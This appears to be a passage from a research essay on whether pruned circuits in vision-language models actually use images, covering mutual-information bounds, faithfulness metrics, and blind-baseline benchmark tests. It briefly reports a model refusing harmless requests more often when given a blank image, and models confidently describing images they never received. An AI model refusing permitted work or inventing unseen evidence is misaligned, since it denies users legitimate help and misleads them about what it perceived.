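$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, r)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, \bar{p})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, r)\right]$$

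Only the last part depends on the choice of $r$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $r = \bar{p}$. The best text-only predictor therefore gives the full model's average answer to each question, and the divergence that remains is

$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, r)\right] = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, in nats, between the image and $A$ given the question, where $A$ is the full model's answer, whether or not it is correct. It measures how much the image reduces our uncertainty about $A$ once we know the question.

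If $I(A;V \mid Q)$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, no text-only circuit can meet the tolerance. If it is smaller, some text-only predictor can. The size penalty will then favour a text-only circuit, provided the masks can produce one that is close enough to this predictor and smaller than the circuits that use the image.

The identity is standard in information theory, and invented numbers show what it allows. Suppose that on 80% of questions the image makes no difference to the full model's answer. On the other 20%, it moves the probability of "yes" to 0.9 or to 0.1, equally often. The best text-only predictor matches the full model exactly on the 80% and gives "yes" 0.5 on the rest, where its divergence is

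$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368$$

The average over all questions is $0.2 \times 0.368 \approx 0.074$ nats, less than half of the stricter tolerance of 0.15 that Shijo and colleagues use. Yet the predictor is reduced to guessing on every question where the image matters.

In this example, the drop in accuracy would be noticeable. If the full model were right on every question, guessing on a fifth of them would lower accuracy by about ten points. The drop is smaller when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose every question asks whether a banana is yellow or green, 95% of the photographs show yellow bananas, and the full model gives the colour in the photograph a probability of 0.9. The image affects every answer, but the best text-only predictor always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.86, and its mean divergence from the full model is only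 0.080. It gets every green banana wrong and still agrees with the full model on 95% of questions.

The full model's confidence mostly determines how many image-dependent questions can fit within a tolerance. The next table is for questions with two options that the image favours equally often, as in the first example.

| Full model's confidence when the image decides | Divergence per question (nats) | Share that fits under 0.15 | Share that fits under 0.25 |
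|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.082 | all | all |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | about 41% | about 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | about 24% | about 39% |

A text-only predictor can therefore match a model more easily when the model's confidence is low. Even if the image always determines which answer is most probable, it changes the probabilities too little to push the predictor's error past the tolerance.

### What the size penalty rewards

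A tolerance allows a set amount of divergence, and the search uses it where it can remove the most computation. In the first example, dropping the image would use about half of a tolerance of 0.15. Under the rule that Shijo and colleagues use to set the weight of the size penalty, the weight at that divergence would be about 38. Making the circuit one percentage point smaller would then lower the training loss by 0.38, while losing the image would raise it by 0.074 for ordinary images. Their method also penalizes mistakes on changed images, but even if that added another 0.074, the smaller circuit would still have the lower loss.

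Whether the masks can produce a text-only circuit is less certain. They can only choose among the parts of a frozen model, and without the image, the remaining parts may give something quite different from the average answer. The penalty in the main search of Shijo and colleagues counts the heads that run at each kind of position, but not the positions those heads read. A head that the circuit needs at the question tokens for reading text can therefore keep reading the image without increasing the penalty. In such a search, a text-only shortcut could easily keep edges from the image that make no difference to the answer.

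The identity also has to refer to a population of questions and images, not to the exact list in a benchmark. If each question in the list occurs with only one image, a table that memorised the answer to each question would reproduce the full model's answers perfectly without any image. A circuit with frozen weights is unlikely to be such a table, and testing it on new questions guards against that possibility. But having only one image per question also makes $I(A;V \mid Q)$ hard to measure, because a researcher has to decide which other images could reasonably have accompanied each question.

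The divergences of real circuits are hard to judge without a reference point. On VSR, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about spatial relations, Shijo and colleagues adapted the method of Haider and colleagues and obtained a circuit from Qwen3-VL-2B that keeps 0.1% of the computation and has a divergence of 0.41. With two options, giving each a probability of one half produces a divergence of at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. On MME, which also has two options, pruning the same model with FLAP to about 60% of its weights gave a divergence of 0.503 and an accuracy of 50.1%, no better than chance. A divergence of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that the circuit can judge spatial relations at all. It is also above both tolerances, so the main extraction would have rejected the circuit.

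A circuit that meets a tolerance on average can still do worse on some questions. Shijo and colleagues point out that a loss of fidelity on a minority of question types can disappear in the mean, which may be why three of their MME circuits lost about five points of accuracy. The same happens in the invented example, where the questions that need the image are the minority.

### A parallel result about training

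Pruning is not the only procedure with this weakness. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, proved a closely related result about ordinary training. The usual training loss is the average of $-\ln p(A \mid Q, V)$, where $A$ is now the correct answer in the data. The best possible model with the image has a loss equal to $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and image are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

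$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

When the questions largely determine their answers, this difference is small, and a text-only model's loss is close to the minimum. More data of the same kind would not help, since the difference would stay the same. Ahmed and colleagues add that the proof shows only that the loss does not rule out such a model, not that training will produce one.

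The result for pruning uses the full model's answers instead of the correct ones, which can change the outcome. If the full model ignored the image, a text-only predictor could copy it perfectly, even on questions whose correct answers depend entirely on the image. Pruning may also be unable to produce a text-only solution that training could, because training can adjust every weight, while a mask can only keep or remove existing parts.

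How much the image adds depends on the kind of question. Ahmed and colleagues tested five large models across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, and found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. They warn that these gains are not estimates of the mutual information, but the range is so wide that results from one benchmark can't be assumed to hold for another.

In one of their experiments, accuracy improved while answers became less tied to evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with their correct images, and accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. But when they replaced the image with a blank or wrong one, the share of cases in which the model answered as if the image supported the question rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The model could still use a valid image when given one and guess otherwise, so this result doesn't prove that it ignored valid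 images. The training data contained no blank or wrong images, so nothing in the loss discouraged guessing.

Their theoretical remedy is a second loss that compares the correct image with several wrong ones for the same question. A model that ignores the image gives all $K$ candidates the same score, so its loss on this comparison stays at $\ln K$. If the image carries any information about the answer, the best solution to the two losses together must use it, but a particular training run may not find that solution. Training with this exact comparison left the rate of unsupported answers close to where it had started. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, did lower it.

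### Why the shortcut is not inevitable

The circuits of Shijo and colleagues are the best available reply to the objection. Their second search determined which kinds of position could read which, and every open connection added to the penalty, including connections to the image that contributed nothing. The question tokens still read the image in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so sparsity does not always close that route. The number of layers in which they read it ranged from 7, in InternVL3-8B on GQA and POPE, to 18, in Gemma-3-4B on the diagrams of AI2D.

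However, both searches trained on changed images as well as ordinary ones, so the connections may have survived because they were needed to handle the changed images. Shijo and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA by extracting circuits without the changed images and then cutting the question tokens' access to the image in the relevant layers. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the cut raised the divergence by 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the circuit trained with changed images and 0.97 for the full model. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$ the increases were 0.51, 0.69 and 0.93. The circuits depended on the image even when training did not specifically require it, though less than those trained with changed images. This is good evidence against the shortcut for one model on one benchmark.

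The identity suggests why a circuit might still keep the image route on some benchmarks. On POPE and MME, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. If the wording gave no further hint and the full model answered with a confidence of 0.9 or more, a text-only predictor would have a divergence of at least 0.368, above both tolerances, so a circuit would have to use the image to pass. Neither condition is certain, because "yes" may be the more likely answer for some objects, and models are often unsure.

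The experiment with the cut connections does not settle whether a text-only circuit was possible for GQA. The circuit extracted without changed images had a divergence of 0.73 after the cut at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, far above the tolerance, but the search had chosen its parts to work with the image. A circuit chosen to work without the image might have a much lower divergence. Settling the question would require knowing $I(A;V \mid Q)$ for the full model's answers on GQA, and any single predictor that lacks the image can only give an upper limit for it.

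## Whether a circuit should match the correct answers or the model's own

On the third view, a circuit is an account of a particular model, so we should judge it by how well it matches that model, including where the model is wrong or ignores the image. Suppose a vision-language model calls every banana yellow, whatever the photograph shows, and a researcher prunes it and finds a circuit that carries no information from the image to the answer. That circuit explains the model correctly, and the only mistake would be to call it visual.

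### Two meanings of "faithful"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an early circuit analysis of GPT-2 Small, proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. Researchers have since measured faithfulness in two ways. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) takes it to mean that the circuit can perform the task, and so measures accuracy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead count the inputs on which the circuit $S$ and the full model $g$ disagree:

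$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i) = g(x_i)\right]$$

The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses both KL divergence and task accuracy.

The main argument for judging a circuit by its accuracy is that a circuit for one task needn't reproduce everything else the model does. For this reason, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* objects to computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. This seems right, since a circuit for the colours of fruit needn't match the full model's probability for "however". But researchers can meet the objection by comparing the circuit with the full model only on the answer options, as Shijo and colleagues do. The remaining disagreement is mostly about questions that the full model gets wrong.

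The POPE circuit that Shijo and colleagues extracted from Qwen3-VL-8B gives the same answer as the full model on 93.7% of questions and scores 0.5 points higher. Each POPE question has two possible answers, so every changed answer either corrects an error or introduces one. The circuit therefore corrected about 3.4% of the model's answers and made about 2.9% wrong. It should suit an engineer who wants a faster model, but as an account of Qwen3-VL-8B it is wrong on all 6.3% of questions where the two differ, including those it corrected.

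### Does the model use the image, and does the circuit?

A model uses the image only if its output depends on which photograph it receives. Showing that the model breaks when a component is removed isn't enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in the text-only model Qwen3-0.6B as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model needed the neurons to be active, but they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question. Edges from image tokens could likewise be necessary without carrying information about the particular photograph.

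That definition gives four combinations. In every row of the table, the full model and the circuit both answer "yellow" when given a photograph of a yellow banana.

| Full model uses the image | Circuit uses the image | Full model on a green banana | Circuit on a green banana | The circuit as an account of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | green | green | right, and visual |
| yes | no | green | yellow | wrong, omits the image |
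| no | no | yellow | yellow | right, but not visual |
| no | yes | yellow | green | wrong, adds the image |

A circuit could use the image even when the full model doesn't. The full model might carry colour information from the image to the answer position, where a strong language prior overrides it. If pruning removed the heads that supply the prior, the circuit's answer would depend on the image. The circuit would then be more accurate than the full model on photographs of green bananas, but a worse explanation of how the model answers.

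Accuracy can't distinguish any of these rows when the questions can be answered from their wording alone. If the wording gives no hint of the answer, a model needs the image to score above chance, and comparing the full model's accuracy with the circuit's can distinguish the rows. A score at chance is harder to interpret, because a model may use the image but misread it.

Fidelity on ordinary photographs can expose a mismatch between the circuit and the model if the photographs vary enough for the mismatch to affect the answers and the tolerance is strict enough to detect it. For a text-only circuit, the mutual information between image and answer determines how strict the tolerance must be. When the circuit and the model match, fidelity can't distinguish the first row from the third. If nearly all the bananas are yellow, a circuit from any row can pass.

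A circuit can diverge from the full model much more than tests on ordinary inputs show. When Shijo and colleagues trained a circuit for Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA without changed images, its divergence from the full model was 0.256 on ordinary inputs and 0.558 after an image swap. This increase was more than twice that of the circuit trained with changed images. Doubling the number of ordinary training questions only reduced the divergence after a swap to 0.512.

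A researcher can tell all four rows apart only by intervening, for example by changing the photograph, keeping the question the same, and recording both the model's answer and the circuit's. But some changes to the photograph reveal nothing, even when the model uses the image.

### Two routes to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It includes a tiny model in which faithfulness can't identify the mechanism. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

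$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A circuit can keep $A$, $B$, both or neither, and nodes outside it are fixed at 0. The table shows the output on the two ordinary inputs, and with $X = 0$ and one node forced to 1.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
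| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary faithfulness compares only the first two columns of outputs. On these columns, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are all perfect, while the empty circuit is wrong whenever $X = 1$. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A,B\}$, the only one that describes the model correctly, and leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. Swapping the two nodes leaves the model unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

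Forcing one node at a time shows which circuit matches the model. With $X = 0$ and $A$ forced to 1, the model outputs 1 but $\{B\}$ outputs 0, which rules out $\{B\}$. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A,B\}$. Without these interventions, we could honestly report only that either node is enough and that the data don't show which the model uses.

We can apply the example, which isn't about images, to vision-language models by reading $A$ as the text route and $B$ as the image route. Take the question "Is the banana yellow?" and let 1 stand for "yes". On a benchmark where the wording and the photograph always favour the same answer, $A$ and $B$ are copies of a single $X$. A text-only circuit and an image-only circuit then both have perfect fidelity to a model that uses both routes.

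The direction of an intervention also matters. Suppose the wording favours "yes" and the researcher replaces a yellow banana with a green one. This sets $B$ to 0 while $A$ stays at 1, so the model still answers "yes" and appears to ignore the image. The image route can be detected only when the wording favours "no" and the photograph supports "yes". Real models combine evidence more gradually, but a strong prior can produce a similar effect.

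$A$ and $B$ are symmetric, but in a real model an image route and a text route need different amounts of computation. A size penalty may therefore select the route that needs less computation, whether or not the model relies on it.

*Interpretability in the Wild* used an earlier version of this example to argue for completeness. Its test removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. If we remove $A$ from the circuit $\{A\}$, nothing is left, but the full model still answers through $B$, so the test shows that the circuit is missing $B$. The number of subsets to remove grows exponentially with the number of parts, so researchers can only try a sample. According to the paper, training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, but parts are more likely to be redundant on a narrow slice of the data. Photographs of yellow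 bananas are one example of a narrow slice.

### Many circuits in one model

The true mechanism of a larger network isn't known in advance, so researchers check whether a circuit is unique by looking for others that pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues did this exhaustively for very small networks trained on logical functions, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found many circuits with zero error, even though their measure compares the circuit with the model rather than with the correct answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had suggested that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

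*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, from May 2026, challenges that suggestion in GPT-2. Its main task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty on the edges it had used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the total. Both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of those sizes. Across 20 such searches, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

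It is less clear that these circuits are separate mechanisms. To test completeness, the researchers removed one circuit and ran the rest of the model, which scored about 46%, close to guessing. But the rest still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the two circuits were independent routes, like $A$ and $B$, the second should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the thousands of other edges left in the model interfere. The result is therefore strong evidence that many small subsets of edges are sufficient, but weaker evidence that the model can do the task in many independent ways.

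A further experiment supports the importance of shared edges. Three edges scored 86.7% by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing them one at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant.

Some of the variety among circuits comes from using accuracy as the target. The researchers ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds and two losses, the KL divergence from the full model and a loss that depended only on the task's answer. The table gives the average accuracy and the overlap between the two least similar circuits. The second task is completing the documentation of a piece of code.

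| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | task answer | 0.064 | 98.65% |
| Names | KL | 0.340 | 96.95% |
| Code documentation | task answer | 0.109 | 99.75% |
| Code documentation | KL | 0.344 | 88.25% |

Matching the model's distribution made the circuits much more alike, although they scored lower. The KL circuits were also larger, but size explains little of the increase in overlap, since random circuits as large as those for code documentation would overlap by only about 0.05. The greater similarity is a good reason to prefer fidelity when the aim is to explain a model, but an overlap of 0.34 still allows many different accounts of which edges matter.

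### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia language models, 75 in total. Their method removed an edge when doing so barely changed the divergence from the full model's output, so it aimed for circuits that match the model's own output.

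The average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Repeated extractions from the same band overlapped by only 0.013 to 0.032 more, so the differences in edges between bands are weak evidence that rare and common words take different routes through the model.

To test what the differing edges did, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions by, on average, 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. The researchers also copied the hidden state at the prediction position from a run on one band into a run on another. In every model except the smallest, the output then matched the copied run's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same band. Neither test gave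 reliable evidence that the different circuits performed different computations.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task that is especially relevant to language priors. A cue determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised one. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits repeatedly extracted for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

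The difference between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling it from memory closely parallels the difference between reading a colour from a photograph and supplying it from a prior. The tests could separate copying from recalling because the same prompt had a different correct answer under each cue. On photographs of yellow bananas, reading and recalling both give "yellow", so a text-only circuit would appear to transfer perfectly to questions meant to test vision.

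*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that a model contains many competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many circuits can implement one mechanism. The tasks and search methods differ, so both could be right. But Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence about mechanisms, because they exchanged internal states and tested circuits across conditions instead of relying on edge overlap and accuracy. Their results directly support only the claims that the search is unstable and that several minimal circuits are interchangeable. The results are compatible with the model having several independent pathways, but don't establish that it does.

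Many circuit evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one. The study also found that, for the edges common to all conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. In a vision-language model, this kind of test could let image information through on edges that the search had discarded, and the researcher would credit the result to the selected edges.

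Redundancy may also depend on how sure the model is. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave two-step questions to three small language models and found that patching a group of 12 neurons could make a model give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, 13 of the 15 with a narrow margin between the answers had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it too, compared with only 4 of the 13 with a wide margin. He chose the cut-off between narrow and wide after seeing some of the data, so this result is tentative. If it holds for images, circuits extracted from uncertain answers would be the least likely to be unique.

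### What this view concedes

On this view, a faithful circuit is evidence about the full model, as those who read pathways off pruned models also hold, and a missing image route can be a finding. But showing that a route is enough doesn't show that it is the route the model uses. In the two-node example, a circuit without the image perfectly matches a model that uses both routes. The absence of an image route is therefore a finding about the model only if the circuit also matches the model when the photograph and the wording favour different answers.

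Preserved accuracy doesn't show that a circuit uses a visual pathway, since the text may have been enough to answer the questions. High fidelity to the full model on the same questions doesn't show it either. But a text-only circuit hasn't failed just because it ignores the image. If the full model ignores a photograph of green bananas, a circuit that correctly calls them green is a worse explanation of the model, even though its answers are better. Before anyone can call a circuit visual, or criticise it for not being visual, they need to know whether the full model needs the image for those questions.

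## Testing without the image

The most direct way to find out how much of a model's accuracy is available from the text alone is to ask it the same questions without the image, a test called a blind baseline. Researchers withhold the image in several ways, and the same model can score very differently depending on the method.

### Ways to withhold an image

The simplest way to test a model without the image is to delete the image tokens and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. *BTS* (2026) estimates a model's language prior this way, because a noised or masked image still leaves some visual input. But some models return empty answers when the image is missing. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models for the sizes of objects in photographs. One of them, Molmo-7B-D, returned an empty answer to every text-only question. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues,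 GPT-5.5 gave empty answers to 79% of questions without the image and 38% with it. Marking empty answers as wrong makes the text look less useful than it is.

Models that answer without the image may still do worse than the text allows. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it was built on, using exam questions that never had images. LLaVA consistently did worse, so a vision-language model given only text doesn't simply perform like its original language model.

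A plain grey or black image keeps the image tokens in place, but the model can treat it as evidence. If the question is "Is there a banana in the picture?" and the model sees a black rectangle, "no" is correct, yet the researcher scores it against the original photograph. A model can also answer "no" to every question when it is given no image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes/no questions fell from 94% to 50% without an image, because it answered "no" every time and half the labels were "no".

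A blank image can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 44 of 100 such requests when they were sent as text alone and 81 when a blank image was included. The researchers measured the average change that the blank image made to the hidden state at the last input token. Adding this change to the text-only requests produced 21 more refusals, and subtracting it from the requests with the image produced 17 fewer. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

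Meivar and colleagues ran both kinds of blind test on the same models. The table gives the percentage of answers within 10% of the true size, for 10,482 questions about everyday objects.

| Model | With image | Grey image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.6 | 1.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.9 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 30.3 | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 21.4 | 28.1 | no answers |
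| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.1 | refused | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.8 | 9.8 | 4.7 |

Qwen3.5-397B keeps about 70% of its accuracy when given only the text, but loses almost all of it when a grey image replaces the photograph. The smallest model in the table does better with the grey image than with text alone. Researchers who report only one blind score should therefore say how they withheld the image, and preferably try more than one way.

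Replacing the image with noise also keeps the image tokens in place. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) draws random pixels whose mean and spread in each colour channel match those of the original image. This destroys shapes and objects, but the paper does not assume that it removes every visual signal. The remaining signal could be a serious problem for questions about colour, since noise matched to a close-up of a yellow banana is yellowish on average.

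Researchers can also remove the image inside the model by replacing the image features. *HNC* (2026) used zeros, which may be far from what the rest of the network normally receives. Average image tokens are closer to the usual range, but they have the same weakness as mean ablation, because an average over photographs of bananas can still encode "yellow". Averaging over unrelated photographs would avoid this, though the result may still not resemble any real image.

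All these inputs are unusual for a model that learned to answer questions from matching images. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the training loss says nothing about how such a model should respond when the image is missing. They suggest that it may fill the gap with the images its training data make likely for the question $q$:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

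Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the model's implicit distribution over possible images given the question. If this relation held exactly and the distribution matched the benchmark's images, the blind run would give the full model's average answer to each question, which is the text-only predictor that best matches the full model. The refusals and the grey-image results show that real models can be far from this ideal, in which case a blind run is a poor estimate of what a text-only circuit could achieve.

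A text-only model trained on the benchmark's own questions and answers avoids the problem of missing images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains such a model on part of a benchmark and tests it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, training raised the blind accuracy of Qwen2-7B by 17.9 points. Training helped little on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Blind runs without this training can therefore miss patterns in a dataset, while a small trained model can miss answers that need wide knowledge. A high score from a trained model shows that the text contains a shortcut, but not that the vision-language model under study uses it or that pruning could isolate it.

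### Frontier models without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known recent blind test in *Mirage*. They use "mirage" for cases where a model describes, without expressing any doubt, an image it never received. To measure how well models could score on benchmarks this way, they removed the images and kept the prompts unchanged, including any instruction to use "the provided image". They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three medical and three general benchmarks, two of which use video. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The average share kept on each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

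These ratios need some care because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on yes/no questions with the image and guesses at random without it. It keeps 62.5% of its accuracy even though it learned nothing from the text. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of the benchmarks also imply lower ratios for Gemini-3-Pro, the newest Google model they tested. It answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, compared with 68.8% with them. It therefore kept 47% of its accuracy, and the gain from the image was larger than its accuracy without the image. This conflicts with their general statement that blind accuracy was always larger than the gain from the image, perhaps because the figures come from separate runs.

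They removed the images from 100,000 training questions in ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on the remaining text. This model had been released about nine months before the benchmark. On held-out questions, the fine-tuned model outscored all the frontier vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that could resemble those in the dataset.

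This result is more informative about ReXVQA than about the losing models. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions and answers in the benchmark's style, which the radiologists presumably had not seen. Still, it outscored experts who had the X-rays in front of them, without using any images. If a vision-language model fine-tuned on ReXVQA kept a top score after pruning, that score would therefore be almost worthless as evidence that the model used the X-rays to reach its answers.

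Asadi and colleagues also found that the wording of a blind test matters. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They infer that a model that behaves as if it had an image can draw on cues that deliberate guessing misses. They acknowledge that the evidence for two separate ways of answering is indirect, and the new instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, which may have affected the score. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tells the model to guess may underestimate how much it can answer blind, so the prompt should be the same with and without the image.

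### Removing the questions that models answer blind

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one model in a comparison answers correctly without the image, then compares the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this left 240 of 1,042 microscopy questions, 514 of 2,000 medical questions and 428 of 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full microscopy set to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

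B-Clean removes some questions that models answered correctly only by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to five models and ten sets of questions. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions and 86% of the yes/no questions, compared with the 70% and 97% that independent guessing would have flagged. Real models share many of their wrong guesses, so rates below those expected from guessing don't show that the text was useless. But the number of flagged questions is a poor measure of how many have a shortcut. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, where it is more informative because lucky guesses are rarely right.

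The questions that remain after cleaning have the opposite distortion. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing on five options. B-Clean keeps only questions that the models got wrong without the image, which favors questions where their priors lead to a wrong answer. Any of these models would score zero if it ignored the image and repeated its blind answers. Accuracy on a cleaned benchmark is therefore a biased measure of visual ability, and Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. A pruning study should therefore include the pruned model in the blind run too.

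Repeated runs can separate lucky guesses from a stable shortcut. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times without images or video on 522 visual reasoning tasks. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 in all three runs. One task was to say what had most likely created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and to cite visible evidence. The model answered that it was a flash flood or debris flow, and invented uprooted trees and torn banks that happened to match the picture. Much of the answer could be inferred from the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" in the question.

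### The gain from the image varies by domain

Later in 2026, newer models did much worse without images on a different kind of question. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten benchmarks that test things like spatial relations and fine detail, and reduced each to two options. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5% with the image and 55.2% without it, and GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% and 54.3%. All 20 models tested scored between 49% and 60% without the image, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By the ratio used in *Mirage*, Gemini-3.8-Flash kept 59% of its accuracy. Counting only points above 50%, it kept 5.2 out of 43.5, or 12%.

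The two results are compatible because how much a model can answer without the image depends heavily on the questions. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with gains calculated from unrounded figures.

| Questions about | Dataset | Blind | With image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
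| Scanned documents | DocVQA | 12 | 89 | 77.3 |
| Text in photographs | TextVQA | 9 | 84 | 75 |
| Infographics | InfographicVQA | 34 | 88 | 54 |
| Chest radiographs | VQA-RAD | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| Pathology | PathVQA | 28 | 46 | 18 |
| Chest X-rays | ReXVQA | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Academic videos | Video-MMMU | 39 | 49 | 11 |
| College subjects | MMMU-Pro | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Microscopy | MicroVQA | 57 | 60 | 3 |
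| Medical exams | MedXpertQA-MM | 41 | 43 | 1.2 |

If pruning stopped a model from using the image at all, its accuracy would collapse on DocVQA but might fall by about one point on MedXpertQA-MM. Preserved accuracy is therefore strong evidence that a pruned model still uses the image on DocVQA, but very weak evidence that it does so on MedXpertQA-MM.

A small gain from adding the image can have more than one cause. On MicroVQA, the models did well without the image, which left less room for improvement. On MMMU-Pro, they did badly with and without it, probably because the test limited the length of replies and cut off many long answers. The comparison also leaves out empty replies, which excludes most of GPT-5.5's results. The results cover five models under one set of conditions, and another model could have a very different gain on the same questions.

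Averages over a dataset also hide differences between questions. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to classify individual questions by the evidence needed to answer them. They ran 14 models with both the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The answer options were always present. People then answered 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks with either the image or the question missing. The researchers labelled a question "redundant" if most people were right both ways and "synergistic" if people needed both parts. The other two labels were for questions for which only the image or only the text was enough.

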